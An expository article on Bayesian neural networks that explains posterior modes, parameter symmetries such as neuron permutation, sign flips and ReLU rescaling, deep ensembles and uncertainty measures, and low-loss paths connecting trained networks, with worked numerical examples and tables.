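# Posterior modes in Bayesian neural networks and whether independently trained networks reach different functions

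## What are a Bayesian neural network, a posterior mode and a deep ensemble?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas ordinary training produces a single value for each weight. The Bayesian approach gives more probability to settings of the weights that fit the data and seem plausible beforehand, then averages the predictions of all possible settings according to their probability. This can be done exactly only for very small networks, so practitioners use substitutes that need less computation. One of the best known is the deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several copies of the same network, each trained from different random starting weights. When the copies' predictions for an input differ, users take this as a sign that the data did not determine the answer.

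Many different weight settings compute exactly the same function. This complicates both Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles, because an average over networks gains nothing from including the same function twice.

### Weights, layers and activations

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, sums them, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, call the number of neurons in a layer its width and the number of hidden layers the network's depth. Common activations in this subject include ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and tanh(z), an S-shaped curve that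 runs from −1 to 1.

With a single input and one hidden layer of n neurons, the network computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙx + bₙ) + c

Here σ is the activation, each neuron has an incoming weight w, a bias b and an outgoing weight a, and c is the bias of the output. θ stands for all these numbers, and "weights" usually includes the biases. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network fits its training examples.

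### From training loss to posterior

The prior, p(θ), describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the answers in the dataset D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The denominator does not depend on θ and only makes the total probability equal one. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives

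−log p(θ | D) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ) + constant

The first term on the right is a standard training loss. In classification it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, summed over the examples. In regression with Gaussian noise it is the squared error, up to a scale factor and a constant.

The second term corresponds to weight decay when the prior is Gaussian. Suppose the prior for each weight has mean zero and variance 1/λ. Its density is proportional to exp(−λ‖θ‖²/2), where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, so the negative logarithm is (λ/2)‖θ‖² plus a constant. This is the penalty practitioners add to keep weights small. Its gradient is λθ, so a gradient step of size η multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, apart from the change due to the data term, which is why the penalty is called "decay". (If the loss is an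 average over N examples and not a sum, the same prior corresponds to a penalty N times smaller.) *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020) therefore describes ordinary training as maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, a search for the weights with the highest posterior density.

### Averaging over the posterior

To predict the answer y for a new input x, the Bayesian recipe takes the prediction of every possible weight setting, weights it by its posterior probability, and adds up:

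p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The result is the posterior predictive distribution. Ordinary training replaces this integral with the prediction from a single weight setting. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that this does the most harm when many weight settings fit the data well, as is usual for large networks. The integral rarely has a closed form, so samplers estimate it by averaging the predictions of weight settings drawn from the posterior.

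A deep ensemble uses an average of the same shape:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, θₘ), with m running from 1 to M

A deep ensemble instead takes the θₘ from the end points of M separate training runs and weights them equally, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds each one. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained every network on the full training set and varied only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They recommended five networks by default. They also tried bagging, which trains each network on a random resample containing only about 63% of the distinct examples, and it made performance worse. Whether the resulting average is Bayesian is disputed, and *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) argues that it is not Bayesian in the classical sense.

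### Modes, basins and copies

A mode is a local peak of the posterior density, so no small change to the weights raises the density. It is also a local minimum of the loss, and the roughly convex region of low loss around it is called its basin. In practice, researchers use "mode" more loosely to mean wherever a training run settles, since few check that it has reached an exact peak.

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) uses "mode" in another way, to mean a unique function. Two weight settings with identical outputs count as one mode in this sense, though they may be two peaks of the posterior. "Functional mode" is a safer name for a group of modes that are copies of one another, counted once.

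*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) defines two networks as functionally equivalent if f(x; θ₁) = f(x; θ₂) for every x in the input domain. Networks that agree on the training data, or on any finite test set, do not necessarily meet this definition.

A network with two ReLU neurons is small enough to check by hand. Let neuron A have incoming weight 1, bias 0 and outgoing weight 2. Let neuron B have incoming weight 3, bias −3 and outgoing weight −1, and set the output bias to zero. Then

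f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(3x − 3)

At x = 2, neuron A contributes 2·2 = 4 and neuron B contributes −3, so the output is 1. If B moves to the first position and A to the second, each keeping its own three numbers, the output is −3 + 4 = 1. The output is unchanged at every other x too, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the same argument for a hidden layer of any width. The swap changes the list of weights from (1, 0, 2, 3, −3, −1) to (3, −3, −1, 1, 0, 2). These two points are about 6.6 apart in weight space but define the same function.

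Besides this permutation symmetry, ReLU networks have a scaling symmetry. Since ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z) for any positive k, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by k and dividing its outgoing weights by k leaves the network's function unchanged. Tanh does not allow rescaling, but since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged.

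| Weight setting | First neuron (w, b, a) | Second neuron (w, b, a) | Output at x = 2 | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 2) | (3, −3, −1) | 1 | 24 |
| Neurons swapped | (3, −3, −1) | (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 24 |
| Neuron A rescaled by 4 | (4, 0, 0.5) | (3, −3, −1) | 1 | 35.25 |
| Halfway between original and swapped | (2, −1.5, 0.5) | (2, −1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 13 |

The last column shows how swapping and rescaling affect the posterior. Functionally equivalent settings have the same likelihood because they make the same predictions. A Gaussian prior depends only on the sum of squares. Swapping leaves that sum at 24, so if the original setting is a peak, the swapped one is a peak of the same height. Rescaling raises the sum to 35.25, which lowers the posterior density even though the function is unchanged. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*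 (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) draws the same contrast between the two symmetries. It also plots the output weights of 10,000 copies of a network with two hidden neurons, trained on a simple classification task. The main peak appears twice in the plot, as a mirror image.

The bottom row of the table shows the result of averaging the two copies' weights. Both neurons become identical, and the network computes ReLU(2x − 1.5), a different function from the one the copies share. Averaging the weights of two copies can therefore change the function they compute. Deep ensembles average the networks' outputs instead, which for two copies returns the original function.

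Two parameter settings can sometimes produce the same function without being related by these symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a ReLU neuron with incoming weight 0. It outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, but no swap or rescaling turns one setting into the other. Such cases have to be handled separately when counting copies, but the swap alone is enough to cause problems for an ensemble.

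### Three senses of "a different function"

Researchers who say that two networks compute different functions may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. Suppose the training data are two points, with output 0 at x = 0 and output 1 at x = 1, and consider three small ReLU networks:

- f(x) = ReLU(x)
- g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)
- h(x) = 1.001·ReLU(x)

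Two networks are **different on some possible input** if their outputs differ for at least one input, which is the exact opposite of functional equivalence. All three networks differ from one another in this sense. Almost any two networks from separate training runs will too, even after one corrects for symmetries, because tiny numerical differences are enough. The test is useful for recognising exact copies, but finding a difference shows very little.

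Two functions are **different on test inputs** if their outputs differ on a chosen set of inputs. If those inputs all lie between 0 and 1, f and g agree perfectly, and f and h differ by at most 0.001. The result depends on which inputs the researcher picks and what they compare. For classifiers, Fort and colleagues measured the fraction of test inputs on which two networks choose different labels. This measure misses differences in confidence. For example, two networks that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) for two classes choose the same label with very different confidence. Fort and colleagues also divided their measure by the error rate of the network under comparison, because less accurate networks disagree more often just by making unrelated mistakes.

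The networks f and g are distinct hypotheses about the data. Both fit the training data exactly, so the data do not favour either, but beyond x = 1 the output of f keeps growing while the output of g levels off. At x = 2, f gives 2 and g gives 1. The network h is f with a small error, so it is not a distinct hypothesis. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, concerns the choice between functions like f and g.

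Wilson and Izmailov use this third sense when they write of "compelling hypotheses for the data", though their terminology is not quite consistent. In places they treat each setting of the weights as a hypothesis, so two symmetry copies would count as two hypotheses. Elsewhere they point out that settings with similar functions are largely redundant in the average, which is the reading that matters for uncertainty estimates.

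No standard measurement captures the third sense directly, so researchers infer it from disagreement on test inputs. This inference can fail in two ways. Ordinary test inputs cannot distinguish f from g, even though the two functions differ. Two classifiers that have learned the same rule can also label an image differently if it is on the border between two classes.

### Measuring disagreement

The usual measure of disagreement in a classification ensemble starts from entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the standard formula for an ensemble of M members with predictions p₁ to pₘ and average prediction p̄:

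mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

The entropy of the average prediction, H(p̄), represents total uncertainty. The average of the members' entropies represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. The difference between the two represents epistemic uncertainty, which is how much the uncertainty about the label would shrink, on average, if one knew which member's weights to use.

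If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each prediction has an entropy of about 0.325 nats. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.693 nats. The mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37 nats.

| Predictions of the two members | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
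| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first three pairs have the same average prediction, so a user who saw only the average could not tell them apart. The first two also disagree equally about the label, but their mutual information differs by a factor of about 18, because mutual information is much higher when the disagreement is confident than when it is hesitant.

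Two symmetry copies make the same prediction on every input, so they always belong with the bottom two rows, and their mutual information is exactly zero. Five copies would make the same predictions as one network while using five times the computation, and they would show no epistemic uncertainty even on inputs where the data don't determine the answer.

The exact Bayesian integral does not have this problem. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* that, for networks with finitely many such symmetries, one representative from each group of copies gives the same posterior predictive distribution as the whole weight space. A deep ensemble of five networks has no such guarantee, because its members can converge to copies of one solution. If most modes are copies, the ensemble may be averaging one function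 with itself. Reviewing earlier work, Deng and colleagues write that independently trained networks often do converge to permuted copies of a solution. Fort and colleagues, however, had concluded from experiments with image classifiers that different random starts lead to entirely different functions.

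## How many posterior modes do symmetries create?

A hidden layer of three different neurons has six possible orderings, so every solution of a network with such a layer appears in at least six places in weight space. For networks of practical size, the number of copies has hundreds or thousands of digits. Because this number depends almost entirely on the architecture, one can calculate it before seeing any data but can't use it to tell how many different functions fit the data.

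### Orderings and sign flips

Take a hidden layer of M neurons, no two of them alike. Any of the M neurons can come first, any of the remaining M − 1 can come second, and so on, which gives M! = M × (M − 1) × … × 1 orderings. The sign flip also gives each tanh neuron two settings, so M neurons have 2^M combinations of signs. Every combination can occur with every ordering, so the total, counting the original, is

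copies of each solution = M! × 2^M

With several hidden layers, the counts for each layer multiply. Reordering one layer's neurons requires reordering the next layer's input weights to match, but the next layer's own neurons can still be in any order. Wiese and colleagues state the product as a lower bound because a network may have further symmetries.

| Network | Formula | Copies of each solution |
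|---|---|---|
| One layer of 3 tanh neurons | 3! × 2^3 | 48 |
| One layer of 48 tanh neurons | 48! × 2^48 | about 3.5 × 10^75 |
| Three layers of 16 tanh neurons | (16! × 2^16)^3 | about 2.58 × 10^54 |
| One layer of 128 tanh neurons | 128! × 2^128 | about 1.31 × 10^254 |
| One layer of 128 ReLU neurons | 128! | about 3.9 × 10^215 |

Adding one tanh neuron to a layer of M multiplies the count by 2(M + 1), because the new neuron can take any of M + 1 positions with either sign. A fourth neuron raises the count from 48 to 384, and a 129th multiplies it by 258.

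Depth adds fewer symmetric modes than width. The networks in the second and third rows of the table both have 48 hidden neurons, but splitting the neurons into three layers lowers the count by a factor of about 10^21, because neurons can be swapped only within a layer. The count falls even though the deeper network has more weights. With one input and one output, it has 593, including biases, against 145 for the single-layer network.

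### ResNet-18 and its residual connections

Laurent and colleagues trained thousands of ResNet-18 networks, a widely used type of image classifier. The layers are convolutional, so each "neuron" is a channel that applies one small filter across the whole image. Channels can be swapped just as neurons can. The network uses ReLU, so there are no sign flips to count. The layers in its four stages have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels.

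Multiplying the factorials of all the layers would overcount a ResNet's symmetries, because its residual connections force some layers to share a channel order. A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, channel by channel. If the input is (a, b) and the output is (c, d), the sum is (a + c, b + d). Reordering only the output would change the sum to (a + d, b + c). The input and output must therefore have the same order, and because each block passes its sum to the next, the inputs and outputs of all blocks in a stage share one order. At the start of the second, third and fourth stages, a convolution on the residual path mixes the channels, which allows a new order.

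Each stage contains two blocks, and each block has an inner layer that the residual path bypasses. These inner layers can take any order. A stage thus has three independent orderings, one for each inner layer and one for the residual path, and the count for the whole network is

(64! × 128! × 256! × 512!)^3 ≈ 3.1 × 10^5934

Without the residual connections, each of the 20 convolutional layers would have its own order. There are five layers at each width, so the exponent outside the brackets would be 5 and the count would be about 10^9891.

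The 2023 preprint by Laurent and colleagues gave a figure "of the order of" 10^6000 for ResNet-18. Its exponent is within about 1% of 5934, so the two calculations agree as closely as such a round figure allows. The version published in 2024 gives 10^1150 for the last layer alone. Its exponent is close to that of 512! (about 3.5 × 10^1166), the number of ways to order the 512 channels that feed that layer.

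Laurent and colleagues also report in the published version that ResNet-18 has 7,680 independent rescalings, which supports the count with three orderings per stage. Residual connections restrict rescaling just as they restrict reordering, which leaves 3 × (64 + 128 + 256 + 512) = 2,880 scales. The network also uses batch normalization, which standardises each channel's values over a batch of examples. This adds one free scale for each of the 4,800 channels it acts on, bringing the total to exactly the reported 7,680.

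### Identical neurons

If two neurons have exactly the same weights, swapping them changes nothing and creates no new copy. Three neurons A, A and B have six orderings but only three distinct arrangements: AAB, ABA and BAA. The orbit-stabiliser theorem of group theory gives the general rule. The number of distinct copies equals the number of symmetries divided by the number of symmetries that leave this particular weight setting as it was. If k of n neurons are identical, k! orderings have no effect, so the count is

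distinct copies = n! / k!

Laurent and colleagues incorrectly give (n − k)! in both the preprint and the published version. For A, A and B, this formula gives one copy instead of three. It is correct only when k is 0 or n, and otherwise its result is too small by a factor of n!/(k!(n − k)!). For one identical pair among 512 channels, that factor is 130,816. A factor of that size hardly matters next to 10^1166, but in a small network with several duplicates the error can be a large part of the answer.

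They also apply the formula to "(nearly-)identical" neurons. If the neurons are only nearly identical, all n! copies still exist, but some lie so close together that their peaks may merge into one.

Counting the modes directly has not worked. Laurent and colleagues tried the MeanShift algorithm, which moves each sample towards the nearest region of high density and counts the places where samples gather. The count depended heavily on how much smoothing they chose, and the method failed to find modes in high dimensions. It also gave poor results for networks with 15 neurons, even though they trained 100,000 of them. If all 15 neurons are in the hidden layer, they have about 1.3 trillion orderings, so the 100,000 networks could have reached at most one in 13 million of them.

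### Rescaling and the Gaussian prior

Permutations and sign flips give separate points, whereas rescaling a ReLU neuron gives a continuous curve. The scale k can be any positive number, so each solution has infinitely many rescaled copies and counting them is meaningless. The curve's effect on the posterior depends on the prior.

For neuron A from the earlier example, with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 2, rescaling by k makes the sum of squared weights k² + 4/k². This sum is 5 at the original setting and reaches its minimum of 4 at k = √2. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior density along the curve therefore peaks at k = √2 and decreases on both sides.

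The same holds for any ReLU neuron. Let P be the sum of its squared incoming weights and Q the sum of its squared outgoing weights. The rescaled total, k²P + Q/k², is smallest when its two parts are equal. If k = e^u, the total is Pe^(2u) + Qe^(−2u), which is strictly convex in u and so has only one minimum. In a deep network, a weight w from neuron j to neuron i is multiplied by kᵢ/kⱼ, and its square becomes w²e^(2uᵢ − 2uⱼ), so the total is again a sum of exponentials. Laurent and colleagues proved that this total has exactly one minimum, apart from some degenerate cases. They called finding this minimum the "minimum-mass problem", where "mass" is the sum of squared weights, excluding biases. The published version uses the name "scaled-representation problem".

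With a Gaussian prior, rescaling adds no peaks, so the count stays at M! for a ReLU layer with M hidden units. Each peak must sit where the prior density is highest along its rescaling curve, since otherwise a slight rescaling would raise the posterior density.

Trained networks do not reach this minimum. Laurent and colleagues tested this on OptuNets, convolutional networks with only 392 parameters that classify handwritten digits. They trained the networks with weight decay, computed the lowest mass that rescaling could achieve, and found that the trained networks always had a higher mass. Each network therefore had infinitely many functionally equivalent versions with a lower training loss, so none was at an exact peak of its posterior.

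Their explanation is that the pull towards the minimum is too weak to stand out against the noise of training on small batches. The gradient's component towards the minimum averaged 0.002, while the full gradient's length averaged about 1.3.

A rough calculation from the OptuNets' training settings supports the same conclusion. When gradient descent takes very small steps, the data term of the loss leaves P − Q unchanged for each ReLU neuron. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies this imbalance by e^(−2λT), where T is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The OptuNets trained for 60 epochs on 60,000 images in batches of 64, with weight decay of 0.0002 and a learning rate that started at 0.04 and halved twice. That makes T about 1,130 and the factor about 0.64, so weight decay alone would have removed only a little over a third of the imbalance.

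Batch normalization is one of the degenerate cases. It divides each channel by its own spread, so shrinking the weights in front of it does not affect the function. Under a Gaussian prior, the density keeps rising as these weights shrink, but at exactly zero the channel would carry no information and the function would break down. No exact peak therefore exists in that direction. (Practical implementations add a small constant to the spread, which breaks the symmetry once the weights are tiny.) When Laurent and colleagues solved the problem for ResNet-18, they set the weights of the affected layers to zero and left them out of the objective.

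### Are there other ways to write the same function?

The formula M! × 2^M is exact only if reordering and sign flips are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. Several theorems from the 1990s settle this for tanh networks. According to Wiese and colleagues, Robert Hecht-Nielsen was among the first to study these symmetries, in 1990, and showed that a minimal set of weight settings can represent every function the network can compute. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen extended the analysis to tanh networks of any depth in 1993, and Kůrková and Kainen covered a broader class of activations in networks with one hidden layer in 1994. The 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues also includes results by Sussmann and by Fefferman and Markel showing that, under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function must have the same architecture and the same weights,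 up to reordering and sign flips.

With one hidden layer, the reason is that no neuron's tanh curve equals a weighted sum of the others and a constant, provided that no incoming weight is zero and no two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias up to sign. So two such sums can agree everywhere only if their terms match one by one. The conditions exclude cases where the matching fails, such as a neuron with outgoing weight zero, whose incoming weight can change without affecting the network's output.

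ReLU curves do not have this property, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Both of the following networks compute f(x) = x:

- ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
- ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1

The neurons of the first network switch on or off at x = 0 and those of the second at x = 1, so no reordering or rescaling can turn one network into the other. Researchers call such cases hidden symmetries. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Petzka and colleagues that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have no hidden symmetries unless two neurons switch at exactly the same inputs, as the two neurons in each network here do. Random starting weights would almost never produce that coincidence in a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

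Deeper ReLU networks have hidden symmetries that don't depend on a coincidence among the weights. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives only numbers that are zero or positive. If its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it outputs zero for every input, so changing them doesn't affect the network's function as long as they stay negative. In work that Zhao and colleagues review, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) described several such mechanisms and proved that when every layer is wider than the input, a set of weight settings with positive volume has no hidden symmetries. In their experiments, the probability that a network had no hidden symmetries rose with the width of the input and the layers and fell with depth. For a deep ReLU network, the product of factorials is therefore a lower bound on the number of copies, but the full set of functionally equivalent settings can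 be larger and have a more complicated shape.

### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have both discrete and continuous symmetries. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. These heads can change places, and so can the neurons in the feedforward layers between attention layers. In a transformer of 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 feedforward neurons, reordering the heads gives (12!)^12, or about 10^104, copies. Reordering the feedforward neurons gives (3,072!)^12, or about 10^112,576.

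Each head also has a continuous symmetry much larger than ReLU rescaling. Its attention scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices. As Zhao and colleagues explain, the scores therefore stay the same if one multiplies the query matrix by any invertible matrix and changes the key matrix to compensate. A second symmetry of this kind links the head's value and output matrices. If each head works in 64 dimensions, the two symmetries together have 2 × 64² = 8,192 free parameters per head.

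A Gaussian prior removes only part of this freedom. It penalises stretching, as it does with ReLU neurons, but rotating a matrix doesn't change the sum of its squared entries. All the rotated versions of a head therefore have the same posterior density, and in 64 dimensions there are 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 independent ways to rotate each pair of matrices. The highest points form a continuous ridge, so for a transformer it makes sense to count ridges rather than isolated peaks.

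Nobody has proved that this list is complete. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) write in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that, for most architectures other than tanh and ReLU networks, it is still unknown whether further symmetries exist and how many there are. Their automated search found new symmetries in several architectures, including pretrained transformers.

However, they look for weaker symmetries, which preserve the network's output on a particular batch of data but may change it on other inputs. One of their constructions applies to a hidden layer with more neurons than the batch has examples. They choose as many neurons as there are examples, change all the other neurons in any way, and then solve linear equations for the chosen neurons' outgoing weights to restore the original outputs on the batch. This works whenever the chosen neurons' activations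 on the batch form an invertible matrix.

If the batch is the whole training set, the resulting setting fits the data exactly as well as before but can compute a different function. Such settings can be distinct hypotheses, like the networks f and g in the earlier example, so they do not count as copies and a Bayesian average needs to include them.

### The posterior as a mixture over orderings

The effect of true copies on the posterior is simple. Laurent and colleagues describe it by starting from a standardised network θ̃, whose neurons are in a fixed order and have incoming weights of length one. To get a draw from the full posterior, one draws a standardised network together with a set of scales Λ and then shuffles the neurons. With |Π| possible orderings, the density is

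p(θ | D) = ∫ (1/|Π|) Σ p(θ̃ = π(Λθ), Λ | D) dΛ

where the sum runs over all orderings π, and π(Λθ) is the setting θ after rescaling and reordering. Only one ordering in the sum puts the neurons of a given θ into the standard order. Every ordering has the same weight, 1/|Π|, but the scales do not have equal weights, because the prior favours some over others.

Their proof concerns the end points of training, which they use to estimate the posterior. If one reorders a network's neurons before training and changes nothing else, gradient descent takes the same path and reaches the same solution, except that the neurons are reordered. A layer's starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, so every ordering of a starting point is equally likely, and so is every ordering of the end point. The argument also covers Adam, a common optimizer, but probably not optimizers that are themselves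 neural networks.

For tanh networks, the same reasoning extends to sign flips if the starting weights are symmetric around zero. If two training runs of the three-neuron network find the same functional mode, the chance that they also reach the same copy is 1 in 48. With 128 neurons, it is about 1 in 10^254. Two trained networks will therefore be far apart in weight space whether or not they compute the same function, so the distance between their weights is not evidence that an ensemble is diverse.

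The mixture also implies that all neurons in a layer have the same distribution of weights across training runs, so each channel should hold the layer's largest weight equally often. Laurent and colleagues tested this on 750 independently trained ResNet-20s, a smaller relative of ResNet-18. The results fitted the prediction very well for the first convolutional layer (p = 0.94) and less well for the final layer (p = 0.023). However, one p-value this low in two tests is weak evidence against a prediction that follows from how the networks are initialized and trained.

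### Why one region is enough

The exact Bayesian average needs only one copy from each group. In a tanh network with one input and three hidden neurons, we can pick that copy by flipping signs until every incoming weight is positive, then sorting the neurons from the smallest incoming weight to the largest. For example, incoming weights of (2, −1, 0.5) become (2, 1, 0.5) and then (0.5, 1, 2). Unless an incoming weight is zero or two have the same magnitude, each weight setting has exactly one copy in the region 0 < w₁ < w₂ < w₃. The other 47 copies each lie in a different region of the same shape.

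Wiese and colleagues use such a division to prove that one copy is enough. Let |E| be the number of symmetries and S any one of the regions. Moving from S to another region changes neither the network's prediction nor, under the usual Gaussian prior, the posterior density. Reordering and sign flips do not stretch space either. Each region therefore contributes the same amount to the integral, and

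p(y | x, D) = |E| ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ, with θ restricted to S

The factor |E| only compensates for S containing 1/|E| of the total probability. The formula omits weight settings that some symmetry leaves unchanged, such as those with two identical neurons, but these typically have zero volume. For the network with 128 tanh neurons, S is about one part in 10^254 of the weight space.

Samples can be scattered over all the regions, because each one gives the same prediction as its copy in S. They do need to cover the different functions, and the number of chains this takes depends on the functional modes, not on the copies.

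Laurent and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for reordering alone, with the neurons in sorted order, and it also holds for ReLU networks. Unlike reordering, rescaling does not cancel out under a Gaussian prior, because rescaled copies have different densities. For ReLU networks, the integral must therefore add up the probability along each rescaling curve, and this total is larger for some functions than for others.

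### Copies times functional modes

If every functional mode consists of isolated peaks with no identical neurons, then

total number of modes = copies per functional mode × number of functional modes

Symmetry determines how many equivalent copies each functional mode has, but the number of functional modes depends on the data as well as the architecture. Wiese and colleagues sampled the posterior of a network with three tanh neurons on two synthetic datasets, then removed the symmetries by resolving the sign flips and grouping similar neurons across samples. On one dataset a single functional mode remained, so the full posterior had 48 peaks. On the other dataset three remained, each corresponding to a visibly different curve through the data, so the full posterior had 144 peaks. They attribute the three modes to the network's limited capacity, which let it fit only part of the pattern,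 in three different ways.

The number of functional modes in larger networks is conjectural. Wiese and colleagues consider a small number reasonable because approximations that explore only a few regions of the posterior predict well. This evidence is indirect, since a method can predict well on average while missing functions that matter for unusual inputs. Laurent and colleagues instead conclude from their ResNet-18s that the posterior is orders of magnitude more complex than symmetries can explain.

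The multiplication is also valid only if the copies are separate peaks. In some overparametrized networks they are not, because even one extra neuron per layer can join all the copies into a single connected set.

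## Are the modes separate peaks or parts of one connected region?

In 2018, two groups of researchers found that a curved path of low loss can connect two trained networks. Earlier evidence had suggested that modes are separate peaks, because the loss rises steeply on the straight line between two trained networks. Later work identified spare neurons as one cause of these low-loss paths.

### Curved paths between trained networks

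In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained two image classifiers from different random starts for each of several architectures, then tested networks along the straight line between the two sets of weights. A VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, had a test error of 90% halfway along the line, no better than guessing. The highest errors along the line were 80% for a 158-layer ResNet and 66% for a wide 28-layer ResNet. They did not match the two networks' neurons before drawing these lines.

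A path between two trained networks can itself be trained to keep the loss low. The simplest version has two straight segments that meet at a bend θ, with the trained networks fixed as the ends. Each training step picks a random point on the path and takes a gradient step on θ to lower the loss there. For a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, this produced a path with nearly constant training loss and test error. Such paths are not unique. For VGG-16, two runs with the same ends found bends 29.6 apart, while the ends were 50 apart.

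Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently reported the same discovery in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. Their method bends a straight line into a low-loss path by adjusting several points along it. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) write in *Connecting the Dots* that Draxler and colleagues conjectured that all optima might lie on a single manifold, meaning a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent.

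Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, write that the code Garipov and colleagues released contains an error and that the procedure does not always yield a low-loss path. The evidence that classifiers are connected does not depend on that code alone, since Draxler's method and a newer layer-by-layer method also find paths between them. Yao and colleagues adapted the layer-by-layer method to one pair of image-generating diffusion models and one pair of small CLIP models, which match images with captions. On the CLIP pair, training loss rose to 6.69 along the path found by Draxler's method but stayed at or below 0.09 along theirs. Failure to find a low-loss path is therefore weak evidence that two networks are disconnected.

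The networks along a low-loss path do not all compute the same function. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of the path with those of a network further along. Averaging two copies of the same function would leave the error unchanged, but the ensemble's error began to fall when the second network was about a tenth of the way along. From 40% of the way, the error was as low as that of an ensemble of the two ends. In the diffusion experiment, the intermediate networks kept roughly the same training loss as the ends but generally produced worse images.

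A nearly constant loss does not guarantee a nearly constant posterior density, because training code usually reports the average loss per example, whereas the log posterior depends on the sum. With 50,000 training images, a rise of 0.01 in the average lowers the log density by 500, and the density by a factor of about 10^217. But even a dip this large may not separate two regions. If the posterior around a solution were a Gaussian in a million dimensions, a typical draw would have a log density about 500,000 below the peak. Almost all the probability lies where the density is far below its maximum, so the number and height of the peaks are a poor guide to the shape of the posterior.

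### How one spare neuron joins the copies

In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) start from a minimal network, which reaches zero loss but could not do so with one neuron fewer. They assume that its solution is unique apart from the order of its neurons, so its minima are isolated points, one for each ordering. They prove that adding one neuron to each hidden layer is enough to join all these points into a single connected set with zero loss.

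The extra neuron works like an empty cup used to swap the contents of two full ones. For example, the network f(x) = 2·tanh(x) − tanh(3x) has two tanh neurons and no biases. We can add a third neuron whose input and output weights are both zero. The steps below then exchange the first two neurons, and the network computes the same function at every point along the way.

| Step | Neuron 1 (w, a) | Neuron 2 (w, a) | Neuron 3 (w, a) | Sum of squared weights |
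|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with neuron 3 spare | (1, 2) | (3, −1) | (0, 0) | 15 |
| Change neuron 3's incoming weight to 1 | (1, 2) | (3, −1) | (1, 0) | 16 |
| Shift outgoing weight from neuron 1 to neuron 3 | (1, 0) | (3, −1) | (1, 2) | 16 |
| Change neuron 1's incoming weight to 3 | (3, 0) | (3, −1) | (1, 2) | 24 |
| Shift outgoing weight from neuron 2 to neuron 1 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | 24 |
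| Change neuron 2's incoming weight to 1 | (3, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 16 |
| Shift outgoing weight from neuron 3 to neuron 2 | (3, −1) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 16 |
| Return neuron 3 to zero | (3, −1) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 15 |

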